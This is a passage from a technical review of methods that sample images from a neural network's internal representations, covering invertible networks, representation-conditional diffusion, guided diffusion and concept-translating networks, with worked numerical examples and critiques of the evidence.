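Here h is a summary of z produced by a small extra network, and s₁, s₂, b₁ and b₂ are ordinary networks that output scales and shifts. To reverse the block, one feeds u′ into s₂ and b₂ and solves the second line for w, which gives w = (w′ − b₂)/s₂. With w recovered, the first line gives u = (u′ − b₁)/s₁.

For example, suppose u = 2 and w = 1, with s₁ = w² + 1, b₁ = 3w, s₂ = 2 and b₂ = u′. Going forwards, u′ = 2·2 + 3 = 7 and w′ = 1·2 + 7 = 9. Going backwards, w = (9 − 7)/2 = 1 and u = (7 − 3)/2 = 2. Squaring is not reversible, since 1 and −1 have the same square, but the backward pass only has to recompute w² from the w it has already recovered. The scale and shift networks can therefore be arbitrarily complicated, provided that no scale is zero. Real NVP ensures this by using exponentials as scales.

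Training also requires the determinant of the block's Jacobian, which measures how much the block stretches space. Each of the two steps leaves one half unchanged, so its Jacobian is triangular and the determinant is the product of the scales, here 2 × 2 = 4. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that with exponential scales, the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the scale network's outputs. Rombach and colleagues stacked 20 blocks and shuffled the entries in each, so that every entry could eventually affect the others.

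### The training loss

If τ spreads a small region of codes over a region of v twice as large, the probability density halves. The density of the codes is therefore the density of v multiplied by the stretch, a rule called the change-of-variables formula:

p(z̄ | z) = N(v) · |det ∂v/∂z̄|,

where N is the standard Gaussian density. Training makes the codes of real images as probable as possible, which means minimising −log p(z̄ | z). For a code with n entries, this is

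½‖v‖² − log|det ∂v/∂z̄| + (n/2) log 2π.

The first term is smallest when v is zero, so by itself it would make τ squash every code towards zero and lose all the variation. The second term prevents this, because squashing makes the determinant small and its negative logarithm large. The third term is constant, so it doesn't affect training.

In the three-pixel network, the natural images with representation (3, 5) are (t, 3 − t, 5) for t between 1.5 and 3. Suppose these values of t are equally common, and τ only has to turn t into a single number v. The simplest candidate is a straight line, v = (t − m)/r. A larger r brings v closer to zero but reduces the stretch, which is 1/r. The average loss is lowest, at 0.58, when m is the mean of t, 2.25, and r is its standard deviation, 0.433.

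However, a linear function cannot turn a uniform distribution into a Gaussian. The natural images only produce values of v between −1.73 and 1.73, while a Gaussian draw falls outside that range about 8% of the time. Drawing v = 2 gives t = 3.12 and the image (3.12, −0.12, 5), which includes a negative brightness.

The best possible map is curved:

t = 1.5 + 1.5 F(v),

where F(v) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below v. Since F is 0.159 at −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.841 at 1, these three draws decode to t = 1.74, 2.25 and 2.76. The images are (1.74, 1.26, 5), (2.25, 0.75, 5) and (2.76, 0.24, 5). Even v = 3 stays just below t = 3, and the average loss falls to 0.41, the lowest value any map can reach.

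The map also has to change with z. For the representation (9, 5), the natural images have t between 4.5 and 9, and v = 1 should decode to 8.29.

The same loss makes v independent of z. The companion paper by Rombach and colleagues derives it from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Apart from a constant, the average loss is the divergence between the distribution of v for a given z and the standard Gaussian, averaged over z. This splits into two parts:

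average KL = I(v; z) + KL(p(v) ‖ N).

The mutual information I(v; z) measures how much information z gives about v, and the other part measures how far the distribution of v over all z is from Gaussian. Neither can be negative, so the loss reaches its minimum only when v is both independent of z and Gaussian. If the straight-line map above adjusts m and r for each z, v has the same flat distribution for every z and is therefore independent of it. The excess loss of 0.18 then comes entirely from that distribution being flat rather than Gaussian.

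### Why the encoder adds noise

The worked example gave v one number because only one coordinate was free. In the real method v always has as many entries as z̄, 128 in most of the experiments, however much z already fixes. (It follows that τ is only invertible for a given z. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, for instance, has 12,544 activations for a 128-pixel-wide image, so z and v together have far more entries than the code.)

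Suppose the code for the three-pixel network is the image itself. Then v has three entries, but the codes for z = (3, 5) lie on a line segment. The inverse of τ has to spread one direction of the Gaussian along the segment and shrink the other two to nothing, so τ has to stretch those two directions without limit. Stretching by a factor of 100 lowers the loss by 4.6 per direction, a factor of a million lowers it by 13.8, and the loss has no minimum. Training could therefore keep lowering the loss without learning anything about t.

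Rombach and colleagues avoid this by making the encoder random. For each image, it outputs a mean and a variance for every entry of the code, then draws the code from the Gaussian with those means and variances. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 in the example, the third entry of the code varies between about 4.99 and 5.01 instead of being exactly 5. Stretching that entry by a factor of more than about 100 now raises the first term of the loss more than it lowers the second.

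Noise is still important in newer models of this type. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that a suitable amount of noise is crucial for training *STARFlow* stably. *STARFlow* is an image generator that also applies an invertible network to an autoencoder's code.

The noise also makes samples match z only approximately. For example, a draw might produce (2.25, 0.75, 5.01), whose representation is (3, 5.01). A deep network could magnify or remove such an error, so the re-encoding check is still necessary.

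### Realistic pictures from AlexNet

Rombach and colleagues first compared their samples with pictures from a trained decoder. For the decoder, they reimplemented the method of *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, also by Dosovitskiy and Brox, which adds perceptual and adversarial losses to reduce blur. Both methods used similar decoder architectures and the same training photographs of animals, mostly carnivores. The table gives the FID (lower is better) at five stages of AlexNet.

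| Stage of AlexNet | Invertible network | Dosovitskiy and Brox |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional layer | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Third fully connected layer | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Output probabilities | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The two methods give similar results through the second fully connected layer, and at the first the difference is within the reported error of 0.7. The decoder gets worse at the third layer and fails completely on the output probabilities.

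That failure probably happened because the decoder couldn't use very small numbers. AlexNet's last step, softmax, turns the 1,000 scores of the third fully connected layer (the logits) into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total of the results. Apart from rounding, this loses only a constant added to every score, so the failure can't be due to AlexNet discarding information. But softmax makes most of the numbers tiny, and earlier work by Dosovitskiy and Brox had found that the small activations held most of the information about colour and position.

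FID compares only whole collections of images, so the invertible network may have had the same difficulty without it showing in the score. If τ ignored z altogether, it would produce random but realistic animals, and FID would barely change. Rombach and colleagues did not report re-encoding the generated images to check for this.

In the companion paper, Rombach and colleagues isolated the benefit of sampling by replacing τ with an ordinary network that predicts a single code from z. They kept the same autoencoder, so its decoder can't explain any difference in the results. They took z from different layers of a network that labels each region of an image. For early layers, the replacement worked about as well as τ. For the last layer, it produced a meaningless average image, while τ still produced coherent animals.

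They also compared two ways of reading that network's output. The samples varied widely when τ received only the final label for each position, but far less when it received the scores behind the labels. With the scores, the animals' colours stayed the same, so the scores still contain information about colour even though the task doesn't need it.

### Pose and glasses in FaceNet

For the face recogniser FaceNet, Rombach and colleagues trained a separate τ on each of several layers, using photographs of celebrities. They drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs and measured how much the pixels varied. The variance grew roughly exponentially with depth, so most of the increase in invariance happened in the deepest layers. Samples from those layers also showed faces turned in different directions, which a face recogniser should ideally ignore.

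By contrast, when the person in the photograph wore glasses, the glasses remained visible in the average of the samples, even for the final layer. If they had appeared in only some of the samples, they would have faded in the average.

The persistence of glasses is stronger evidence about what z contains than the variation in pose. Glasses are uncommon in photographs of faces, so if z contained no information about them, most samples would lack them. Their persistence must come from z. Pose may vary because z lacks it or because τ failed to extract it. Parde and colleagues could read head angle from the final features of two other face recognisers with a linear classifier. Repeating their test on FaceNet's final layer would show which explanation is right.

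Rombach and colleagues conclude that FaceNet uses glasses as a feature of identity, which they call a weakness. The samples show that FaceNet's code contains information about glasses, but such information can still have little effect on the distances FaceNet uses to compare faces. They measured those distances separately, using a second INN that splits the code into human concepts, which a later section covers.

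### Texture and shape in two classifiers

Around 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, so an elephant's skin would matter more than its outline. Training on stylised images was supposed to remove this bias, because these images keep an object's shape but replace its texture with that of a painting.

Rombach and colleagues tested the idea on two copies of the classifier ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and one on stylised versions. They used the layer just before the class scores. They replaced their own autoencoder with BigGAN, a pretrained image generator whose input is a code of 268 numbers, and trained τ on images it generated.

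Samples from the ordinary network's representations of pure texture patches showed whole objects of the matching class, but samples from its representations of stylised images did not resemble the objects in them. The network trained on stylised images did recognise those objects, and samples from its representations of sketches were realistic pictures of the sketched objects. Rombach and colleagues took this as further support for the texture hypothesis.

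A patch of fur belongs to the fibre of its own representation, the set of inputs that produce it. Yet the samples show complete animals, because BigGAN learned to make pictures of ImageNet objects and turns almost any code into one of them. The texture patches, stylised images and sketches were also unlike anything τ had trained on, so we can't assume that the samples match the representations of these inputs. Re-encoding the samples to check this would have been especially useful here.

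More recent measurements also complicate the hypothesis. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a paw, it kept only 28%. People kept 76% in that condition, and a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%.

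The 80% figure probably understates the role of texture, because the filter removed only about half of it by the study's own measure. The 28% figure is harder to reconcile with a strong texture bias, since shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact. Both sets of results could still be correct. The samples suggest that texture can be enough to evoke a class when the image contains nothing else, while Burgert and colleagues measured what the network needs to recognise ordinary photographs, so the samples alone would give too simple an account of the ordinary ResNet-50.

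### Following an adversarial attack through the layers

Because τ runs in both directions, it can also extract v from a real image. Rombach and colleagues used this to study how an adversarial attack changes a representation. They attacked ResNet-101 with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. One photograph of a Siamese cat looked almost unchanged after the attack, but the network classified it as a mountain lion.

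For each layer, they computed v from the original photograph x and the representation z* from the attacked one, x*. They then decoded the combination:

v = τ(E(x) | Φ(x)),  z* = Φ(x*),  picture = D(τ⁻¹(v | z*)).

Holding v fixed should keep the details the layer ignores, so any change in the picture comes from the change in z. The picture still showed the cat in early layers but gradually turned into a mountain lion in deeper ones.

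On the three-pixel network, the image (2, 1, 5) has t = 2, so F(v) = 1/3 and v = −0.43. If an attack changed the representation to (9, 5), the same v would give t = 4.5 + 4.5/3 = 6 and the image (6, 3, 5). The first pixel is still twice as bright as the second, so it looks like v has preserved this detail.

The training loss doesn't guarantee this, though. Suppose τ reversed the sign of v whenever the first two pixels added up to more than 6. Then v would still be Gaussian and independent of z, and the loss would be the same. But the combined image would be (7.5, 1.5, 5), with a ratio of five to one. A smooth network probably wouldn't reverse the sign so abruptly, but the meaning of v could still change gradually from one representation to another. A background or pose that carries over in these pictures is therefore weaker evidence than a feature that stays constant across many samples for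 a single z.

Rombach and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the code each layer ignores. They divided the average variance of z̄ for a fixed z by the total variance of z̄ over all images. Suppose the three-pixel network produces the representations (3, 5) and (9, 5) equally often. The first pixel has a variance of 0.1875 among images that share one representation and 1.6875 among those that share the other, an average of 0.94. Its variance over all the images is 6, so the network ignores about 16% of the variation in that pixel.

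In ResNet-101, this fraction rose with the attack's effect on the pictures, and Rombach and colleagues concluded that growing invariance causes vulnerability to attacks. But both quantities increase with depth, so they would rise together even if neither caused the other. Comparing networks with different invariances at the same depth would be a better test.

The pictures also leave out the attacked photograph, although it belongs to the same fibre. It has the representation z* and looks like a cat, but the deep-layer pictures for z* show a lion. The invertible network could approximately reproduce the cat by using the v computed from the attacked photograph, but that v is presumably so improbable under the Gaussian that random draws would almost never produce it. Someone who saw only the samples would conclude that the network being studied gives different lions the same representation,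 and would miss that it gives a cat that representation too.

### Do the samples stay on the data distribution?

Rombach and colleagues say their approach guarantees correct visualisations and sampling "without leaving the underlying distribution". This would be true if the autoencoder were perfect and τ reached the minimum of its loss. In practice, whether it is true depends on choices unrelated to the network under study.

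The autoencoder reduces a three-colour image of 128 × 128 pixels from 49,152 numbers to a code of 128 numbers. This loses fine detail, which the decoder replaces with something plausible. If a classifier ignores the exact pattern of a leopard's spots and the code doesn't record it either, no choice of v will vary the spots correctly, and the samples would understate the invariance.

The autoencoder's loss partly determines what the code drops. This loss compares images by their features in VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, so a difference that hardly affects those features adds little to the loss. AlexNet and ResNet learned the same task from the same photographs, so they may well ignore some of the same differences. The samples are most likely to miss these shared invariances. The autoencoder's additional adversarial loss should reduce the problem, but it only encourages realistic-looking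 images.

The training images determine what counts as natural. When Rombach and colleagues trained τ on animal faces and applied it to FaceNet, which had learned only human faces, the samples were animals and kept some resemblance to the input even at the last layer. If FaceNet could not distinguish some human face from a particular cat, that face would still never have appeared among the samples, because τ had not learned to produce human faces.

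The training set also contains very little data for any particular z. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) points out that a detailed representation usually has only one matching image in the training set. The invertible network can't learn directly from one image how images with that exact representation vary, so it has to estimate this from images with similar representations. If it treats representations as more alike than they are, the samples will vary too much and make the representation seem more invariant than it is.

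Numerical errors can add to these problems. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) found that common invertible architectures can stop being invertible in practice (*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*). Reversing a coupling block means dividing by its scales, so a very small scale magnifies rounding errors. They also found that sampling could fail, and that the change-of-variables formula could fail even on data similar to the training data.

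Even without these faults, the samples would cover only the natural fibre, because Rombach and colleagues deliberately exclude unnatural and adversarial images. They would help in checking whether a face recogniser ignores pose, but not in finding what could fool it.

### What replaced it

Other researchers soon found simpler ways to generate many pictures from one representation. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a generator that takes a classifier's logits and a random noise vector. A second network scores whether each picture looks real and whether it fits the logits. This directly penalises the generator for ignoring the logits, although the second network has to learn what a matching picture looks like.

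Their pictures preserved colour, texture and much of the background, but not left–right orientation, exact positions or the number of objects. They argue that earlier reconstructions from logits looked poor because of weak decoders, not lost information. Four people compared pictures made from the same classifier by the new method and by Dosovitskiy and Brox's method, and judged the new method's pictures closer to the original 87.5% of the time. But the generator doesn't run backwards, so it offers no direct way to extract v from a photograph and combine it with another representation.

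Bordes and colleagues replaced the autoencoder and the INN with a single diffusion model that receives the representation directly. They also checked whether the samples matched the intended representation, which FID could not measure in the AlexNet comparison. Later work has mostly followed their approach. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses their model to visualise a new image encoder, and *FeatInv* (2025) adapts a pretrained diffusion model to whole grids of features.

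Rombach and Esser moved to diffusion with the model behind Stable Diffusion, which keeps the two-stage design of an autoencoder and a generative model of its code. Invertible networks have since improved as image generators too. Gu and colleagues trained one with 3.8 billion parameters whose pictures approach the quality of the best diffusion models, though they didn't build it to study other networks.

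*Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) retains part of the original idea, combining an approximate inverse of a classifier with a diffusion model. Given only the classifier's scores for 40 facial attributes, the method generates a face that should receive the same scores. Across 100 test photographs, the generated faces matched the originals on 92.3% of the yes-or-no attributes. Some agreement is expected by chance, since two random faces will usually both lack a rare attribute such as baldness, so the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the score for randomly paired photographs.

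## Sampling images with diffusion models

An invertible network paired with an autoencoder can vary only the details that the autoencoder's code records. Bordes and colleagues avoid that limit with a representation-conditional diffusion model (RCDM), which produces pixels directly from a representation.

Training takes a photograph x, computes its representation z = Φ(x), and mixes the photograph with Gaussian noise η:

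x_k = √a_k · x + √(1 − a_k) · η.

The number a_k falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so x_k ranges from a nearly clean photograph to nearly pure noise. The diffusion network receives x_k, the step number k and the representation z, and outputs a prediction η̂ of the noise η. Its loss is the squared error ‖η̂ − η‖². RCDM trains only the diffusion network, keeps the network under study fixed, and uses no class labels.

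A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise, removing a little of the predicted noise, adding back a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeating until the image is clean. For the same z, different random noise produces a different picture.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder with squared error and got blurry averages. Diffusion models also use squared error, but they produce sharp images because the network makes many small predictions instead of one. In the three-pixel network, the natural images with z = (3, 5) are (t, 3 − t, 5) for t between 1.5 and 3. When a_k is 0.01, the noisy image locates t only to within about 7, which is much wider than that range, so the best guess at the clean image is the average, (2.25, 0.75, 5). When a_k is 0.99, it locates t to within about 0.07. In between, the random noise moves the image towards one end of the range and later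 predictions follow it, so the process ends at a single image such as (1.8, 1.2, 5).

The representation enters the diffusion network at many points. A linear layer first reduces z, which has 2,048 numbers in most of the experiments, to a vector of 512. Every residual block in the network then uses that vector for conditional batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel's activations to a standard mean and spread, multiplies them by a learned number γ, and adds another, β. In the conditional version, γ and β depend on z:

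output = γ(z) · (activation − mean) / spread + β(z).

For example, if one channel helps to draw fur, the representation of a dog can amplify it and the representation of a car can switch it off. Bordes and colleagues also tried feeding z in alongside the step number and saw no difference in the pictures.

### Reading the samples

As with the invertible network, features shared by all the images sampled from one z come from z, and z does not encode the features that vary between them.

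The rule has the same weakness, since a feature may vary simply because the generator failed to use information that z contains. Bordes and colleagues showed this with an encoder trained on ImageNet with DINO. They gave it flat coloured maps that label each region of the street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset. An RCDM trained on ImageNet photographs reconstructed these maps badly, but a second RCDM, trained on the maps and using the same encoder, reconstructed them almost perfectly. The information was therefore in z, although someone who saw only the first RCDM's images would have concluded that the encoder had lost it.

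### The backbone and the projector

Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR, SwAV, Barlow Twins, VICReg and DINO train a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, with different crops and colours. The loss encourages invariance to those alterations, but it applies to the output of a projector, a small network on top of the main one (the backbone). Users normally discard the projector after training because classifying ImageNet photographs from backbone features is often 10 to 30 percentage points more accurate than from the projector's output, though the reason for this gap was unclear.

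Bordes and colleagues trained a separate RCDM on each representation. Samples conditioned on backbone representations stayed close to the original photograph. Those conditioned on projector representations kept the general kind of object but varied much more, and sometimes changed its class.

They then altered a photograph by shifting it vertically, zooming, or removing or changing its colour, and generated new samples from each altered version. Samples from the backbones reflected changes in scale and colour, including the switch to greyscale, but not vertical shifts. Samples from the projectors mostly showed little effect from the alterations, although DINO's still reflected changes in scale and SimCLR's kept some of the background. So the training does produce the expected invariance, but mostly in the projector, which users discard.

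The evidence about the backbone is the stronger part of this finding. If samples turn grey when the photograph does, z must encode whether the photograph is grey. This information may still take up very little of z, because a generator, like a linear classifier, can amplify a small but consistent shift.

The projector may appear invariant only because the RCDM extracts too little information from its features. Linear classifiers trained to name ImageNet categories offer some independent evidence that the invariance is real. For Barlow Twins, their accuracy was 72.6% on backbone features and 62.9% on projector features. For the three other networks tested, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.2%, from 74.8% to 64.9% and from 72.3% to 62.2%. The projector therefore makes categories harder for a linear classifier to identify, but this reveals little about colour or scale. Training the same kind of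 classifier to detect greyscale images would more directly test the invariance that the pictures suggest.

The choice of alterations does affect the backbone. Bordes and colleagues trained a network with VICReg using only crops, with no colour changes. Samples based on a guitar then reproduced its colours but not its shape. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so the network could presumably match them by colour and had little reason to learn anything else. Even with the usual alterations, the representation of a parrot produced vehicles in the parrot's colours after one pass through the training data, and accurate shapes appeared only later in training.

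Bordes and colleagues also compared the self-supervised networks with a ResNet-50 trained on labels. Its samples varied more than those from the self-supervised backbones, especially in the background, but less than those from the projectors. They repeated Rombach and colleagues' test with adversarial attacks, pushing a photograph of a dog towards the class "lion". Samples from the supervised network showed lions even when the attack was too weak to see, while those from the self-supervised networks still showed dogs, sometimes of another breed, until the attack was visible.

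### Checking the samples by rank

To check RCDM's samples, Bordes and colleagues re-encoded each one and ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by how close their representations were to the sample's, with the closest ranked 1. The photograph that supplied z had a mean rank of 1.00 for DINO and Barlow Twins, 1.01 for SwAV and 1.16 for SimCLR, but 5.65 for the supervised network.

Their explanation is that training on labels pulls all the photographs of a class together, so a small error in the representation is enough to change which photograph is nearest. Self-supervised training tends to push different photographs apart. In their DINO and SimCLR examples, the samples were also closer to the target than any training photograph, which is a harder test than ranking first.

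The supervised network's poor rank also weakens the comparison above. If its samples match z less closely, some of their extra variation may come from RCDM's errors rather than from what the network ignores.

### Later uses of the same idea

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* introduced I-JEPA, an encoder that learns without altered copies of images. It learns by using part of a photograph to predict the representations of hidden blocks. To see what these predictions contain, the I-JEPA team averaged the predicted vectors for a hidden block and trained an RCDM to turn the average into an image. When the hidden block covered the back of a bird or the top of a car, the samples showed that part in the correct pose, but fine detail and background varied between samples.

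The team also compared I-JEPA's encoder with one trained by MSN, which, unlike I-JEPA, uses altered copies. Samples from I-JEPA kept the objects and their poses, whereas samples from MSN varied in pose, scale and even the number of objects. The two encoders had different architectures, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. In tests with linear classifiers, I-JEPA was much better at predicting depth (72.4%) than two methods similar to MSN, DINO (53.4%) and iBOT (62.8%), but all three were within about a point of each other at counting objects. The MSN samples are therefore not enough to conclude that training on altered copies generally destroys information about number.

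A ResNet-50 produces a 7 × 7 grid of features and averages it into the single vector that RCDM uses. *FeatInv* instead supplies the whole grid to a version of Stable Diffusion through a ControlNet, a trainable side network whose outputs are added to those of the frozen model. For ResNet-50, the features of the generated images had a median cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original features, compared position by position. In 87% of cases, the class that the network predicted for the original image was among its top five for the generated image. When the generator received only the averaged vector, these figures fell to 0.09 and 47%.

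The drop in cosine similarity is expected, because the average doesn't determine what each position should contain. The drop from 87% to 47% is more informative, because ResNet-50 computes its class scores from the averaged vector alone, so that vector contains everything needed to reproduce the prediction. A perfect generator would score 100% in both cases, so the shortfall must come from the generator.

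*FeatInv* also tested the images on other networks. Images made from ResNet-50's features gave a top-five match 85% of the time in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and 87% in SwinV2, a vision transformer. The images are therefore unlikely to rely on patterns that only ResNet-50 responds to.

### Guiding a diffusion model without training it

RCDM and *FeatInv* need a new generator, or at least a new side network, for each representation, and neither compares the picture with z during generation. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) steers an existing Stable Diffusion model towards z at every step.

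Stable Diffusion removes noise from an autoencoder's code instead of from pixels. Let c_k be the noisy code at step k and η̂ the predicted noise. Rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of the clean code:

ĉ = (c_k − √(1 − a_k) · η̂) / √a_k.

The autoencoder's decoder D turns this estimate into an image, and the network under study encodes the image. The loss is the squared distance from the target representation:

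L = ‖Φ(D(ĉ)) − z‖².

Backpropagation through all three networks gives the gradient of L with respect to c_k, which the method adds to the predicted noise:

η̂′ = η̂ + w∇L.

Since the sampler subtracts the predicted noise, adding the gradient to it moves the image in a direction that reduces L. The early estimates of the clean image are poor but good enough to guide the search in the right direction. Shirahama and colleagues rescale the gradient to the same length as η̂, clip its extreme values, and set w to 4.

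For the three-pixel network, suppose the current clean estimate is (2, 2, 5) and the target is (3, 5). The estimate's representation is (4, 5), so L is 1 and its gradient with respect to the pixels is (2, 2, 0). Subtracting a quarter of the gradient gives (1.5, 1.5, 5), whose representation matches the target exactly. As in pixel optimisation, the gradient changes the first two pixels equally, so only the diffusion model determines how their sum is split between them.

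One pass through the sampler's 1,000 steps did not bring the image close enough to the target. Shirahama and colleagues therefore repeat each step by adding noise to the result and removing it again under guidance. They repeat the first five steps, which largely settle the layout, 1,000 times each and the others eight times each, for a total of almost 13,000 guided updates per image. On one consumer graphics card, an image took about two and a half hours on average (8,951 seconds for ResNet-50 and 8,830 for CLIP).

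*FeatInv* took 45 to 60 hours to train on two graphics cards, then about 4 seconds to generate each image. Ignoring differences in hardware, training it takes about as much computing time as generating 40 images with guidance. Guidance makes sense for a few targets or a quick look at a new network, but using it to draw hundreds of samples per photograph, the number Rombach and colleagues drew for FaceNet, would take weeks for each one.

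### Why the two checks on RCDM disagree

Shirahama and colleagues compared guidance with RCDM on a supervised ResNet-50, using the features of 100 photographs from COCO and 100 from ImageNet. Three graduate students rated how well each generated image matched its original, on a scale from 1 (no main object recognisable) to 4 (acceptable).

| Image | Mean squared distance from target | Rated unrecognisable, ImageNet | Rated unrecognisable, COCO |
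|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, best image of the run | 8.6 | 15.3% | 19.0% |
| Guidance, final image of the run | 24.4 | not rated | not rated |
| Nearest other photograph in the dataset | 70.7 | not rated | not rated |
| RCDM | 277 | 12.6% | 30.6% |

By this measure, RCDM's images are much farther from the target than an ordinary photograph is, which seems to conflict with its near-perfect ranks. This is partly because RCDM achieved those ranks with self-supervised networks. It did worst with the supervised network, where its mean rank was 5.65, and this comparison uses that type of encoder. Half the photographs also come from COCO, while RCDM was trained only on ImageNet.

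The two measures also test different things, because a rank shows only whether the sample is closer to the original than to other photographs. Suppose a sample lies at a squared distance of 277 from the target, and another photograph lies at 70.7 from the target in an unrelated direction. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between the sample and that photograph is about 277 + 70.7, or 348. The original is closer to the sample, at 277, so it ranks first. A generator can therefore get a perfect rank even when its sample is farther from the target than another photograph is.

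The comparison also favours guidance because guidance minimises the same distance that the table reports. Shirahama and colleagues then kept the image with the smallest distance at any point in the run, while RCDM had one attempt. The final images give a fairer comparison. Their mean distance of 24.4 is almost three times that of the best images but still far below RCDM's, so guidance does match more closely. Drawing many RCDM samples and keeping the closest would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

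Matching the features more closely did not reliably make the images more recognisable. Across both sets of photographs, raters found 17.1% of the guided images unrecognisable. On ImageNet, guidance and RCDM had the same average rating, 2.40, although the guided images matched the features far better. On COCO, which was outside RCDM's training data, guidance did better, averaging 2.22 against RCDM's 1.86.

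Shirahama and colleagues suggest that the unrecognisable images reflect imperfections in ResNet-50's features. Strong guidance may also have made Stable Diffusion produce images unlike any in its training data. Whatever the cause, the images with small distances are approximately on the fibre, which shows that ResNet-50's features barely distinguish them from the original photographs. But they don't show which natural variations ResNet-50 ignores. RCDM's samples seem to show this better, but at a distance of 277 they may differ from the original in ways that ResNet-50 does detect.

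### CLIP's images and captions

Guidance worked better on a CLIP image encoder. The mean squared distance was 0.076, compared with about 1.3 for the nearest other photograph, and all 200 generated images were closer than that photograph. The raters recognised a main object in about 90% of the images. A few failures were striking, including a wolf with its body parts wrongly connected and a grey fox that nobody could recognise. Shirahama and colleagues think the wolf may mean that CLIP's representations depend little on how an animal's body parts are connected. One picture is weak evidence, since Stable Diffusion could also have drawn the wolf badly. Comparing CLIP's representations of intact and rearranged animals would be a better test.

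CLIP places images and captions in the same space, so a caption can also supply the target. Shirahama and colleagues tried this with the captions of the 100 COCO photographs. The generated images looked nothing like the photographs, and their mean squared distance from the targets was 66.3. Much of this distance arose because the caption vectors were longer, with an average length of 10.1 compared with 2.1 for the image vectors. Shrinking the caption vectors to the usual length for images reduced the distance to 2.5, and some of the objects in the captions, such as a train or a building, could then just be made out.

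Since CLIP learns to align the directions of image and caption vectors, cosine similarity is the fairer measure. The real photographs had an average similarity of 0.25 with their own captions and 0.10 with other captions. The generated images reached 0.60 without rescaling and 0.65 with it. Ranking the pictures by CLIP similarity would therefore wrongly place images that people could hardly interpret above the correct photographs.

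Shirahama and colleagues conclude that no real images lie near the caption vectors, in line with earlier findings that CLIP keeps images and text in separate regions. As a control, they multiplied the vectors of real photographs by 0.8 and 1.2. Guidance still produced recognisable images, so unusual vector length alone does not explain the failure with caption vectors. A better generator might find suitable images, but the simplest explanation is that no natural image maps to a caption vector. Reconstruction methods will still return a picture for such a target, so it is worth checking how far the picture's vector is from the target before interpreting the result.

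### New decoders in 2026

Recent image generators use similar methods to turn representations into pictures. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a decoder should generate the detail missing from a deep representation instead of predicting a single answer. Its system, RevFlow, starts from a class label and generates features for the last layer of a DINOv3 encoder. It uses those to generate features for a much earlier layer, which it then decodes into pixels. Both generating stages use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that mixes the target and the noise along a straight line.

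RevFlow reconstructs photographs with a PSNR of 30.25 decibels, compared with 18.09 for Zheng and colleagues' decoder. In one example, that decoder turned a grey hat red, while RevFlow kept it grey. But RevFlow's extra detail comes from an earlier layer, as it does in the decoders that combine several layers, so the comparison doesn't show that the last layer contains the hat's colour.

The middle stage could help to answer that question. Given the last-layer features of a real photograph, one could sample the early-layer features many times and decode each result. If the hat comes out in several colours, the last layer probably doesn't determine its colour. Shi and colleagues built RevFlow to generate images quickly, and they add noise to the last-layer features during training because the generated features are imperfect. A visualisation would need to keep that noise as low as possible,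 because the noise would also make the images vary.

Diffusion models can now also start from a real photograph, as the invertible network could. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a sampler called DDIM that adds no fresh noise, so each step is a fixed calculation that can run in either direction. Running the sampler from the photograph towards noise, conditioned on the photograph's representation z, gives a code that plays the role of v. Running it back from this code with the same z approximately recovers the photograph, and running it back with an edited z produces a changed version. Each direction takes 20 steps.

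## Translating representations into human concepts and editing them

When many pictures are sampled from one representation, the viewer has to notice what varies. Glasses are easy to notice, but a slight change in apparent age is harder, and the pictures don't show how strongly the network's output depends on either. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, trained an INN to translate a representation into groups of numbers, each standing for one human concept. Changing one group and translating back edits that concept, and the network under study can then process the result.

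### Why one unit is rarely one concept

Esser and colleagues cite evidence that networks usually spread a concept over many units and use each unit for several concepts, so editing a concept is usually not as simple as finding its unit and changing that. This distributed coding helps networks handle noisy and varied inputs, but it makes single units hard to interpret.

Suppose two units encode how much a person is smiling, s, and how prominent their glasses are, g:

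u₁ = s + g,  u₂ = s − g.

A face with s = 2 and g = 1 gives (3, 1). Neither number corresponds to "smiling" or "glasses", and changing either one alone changes both concepts. But half the sum of the units is s and half their difference is g, so the representation contains both concepts, each as a combination of the units. In a deep network the right translation may not be linear, so Esser and colleagues learn it.

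### Concept factors and the residual

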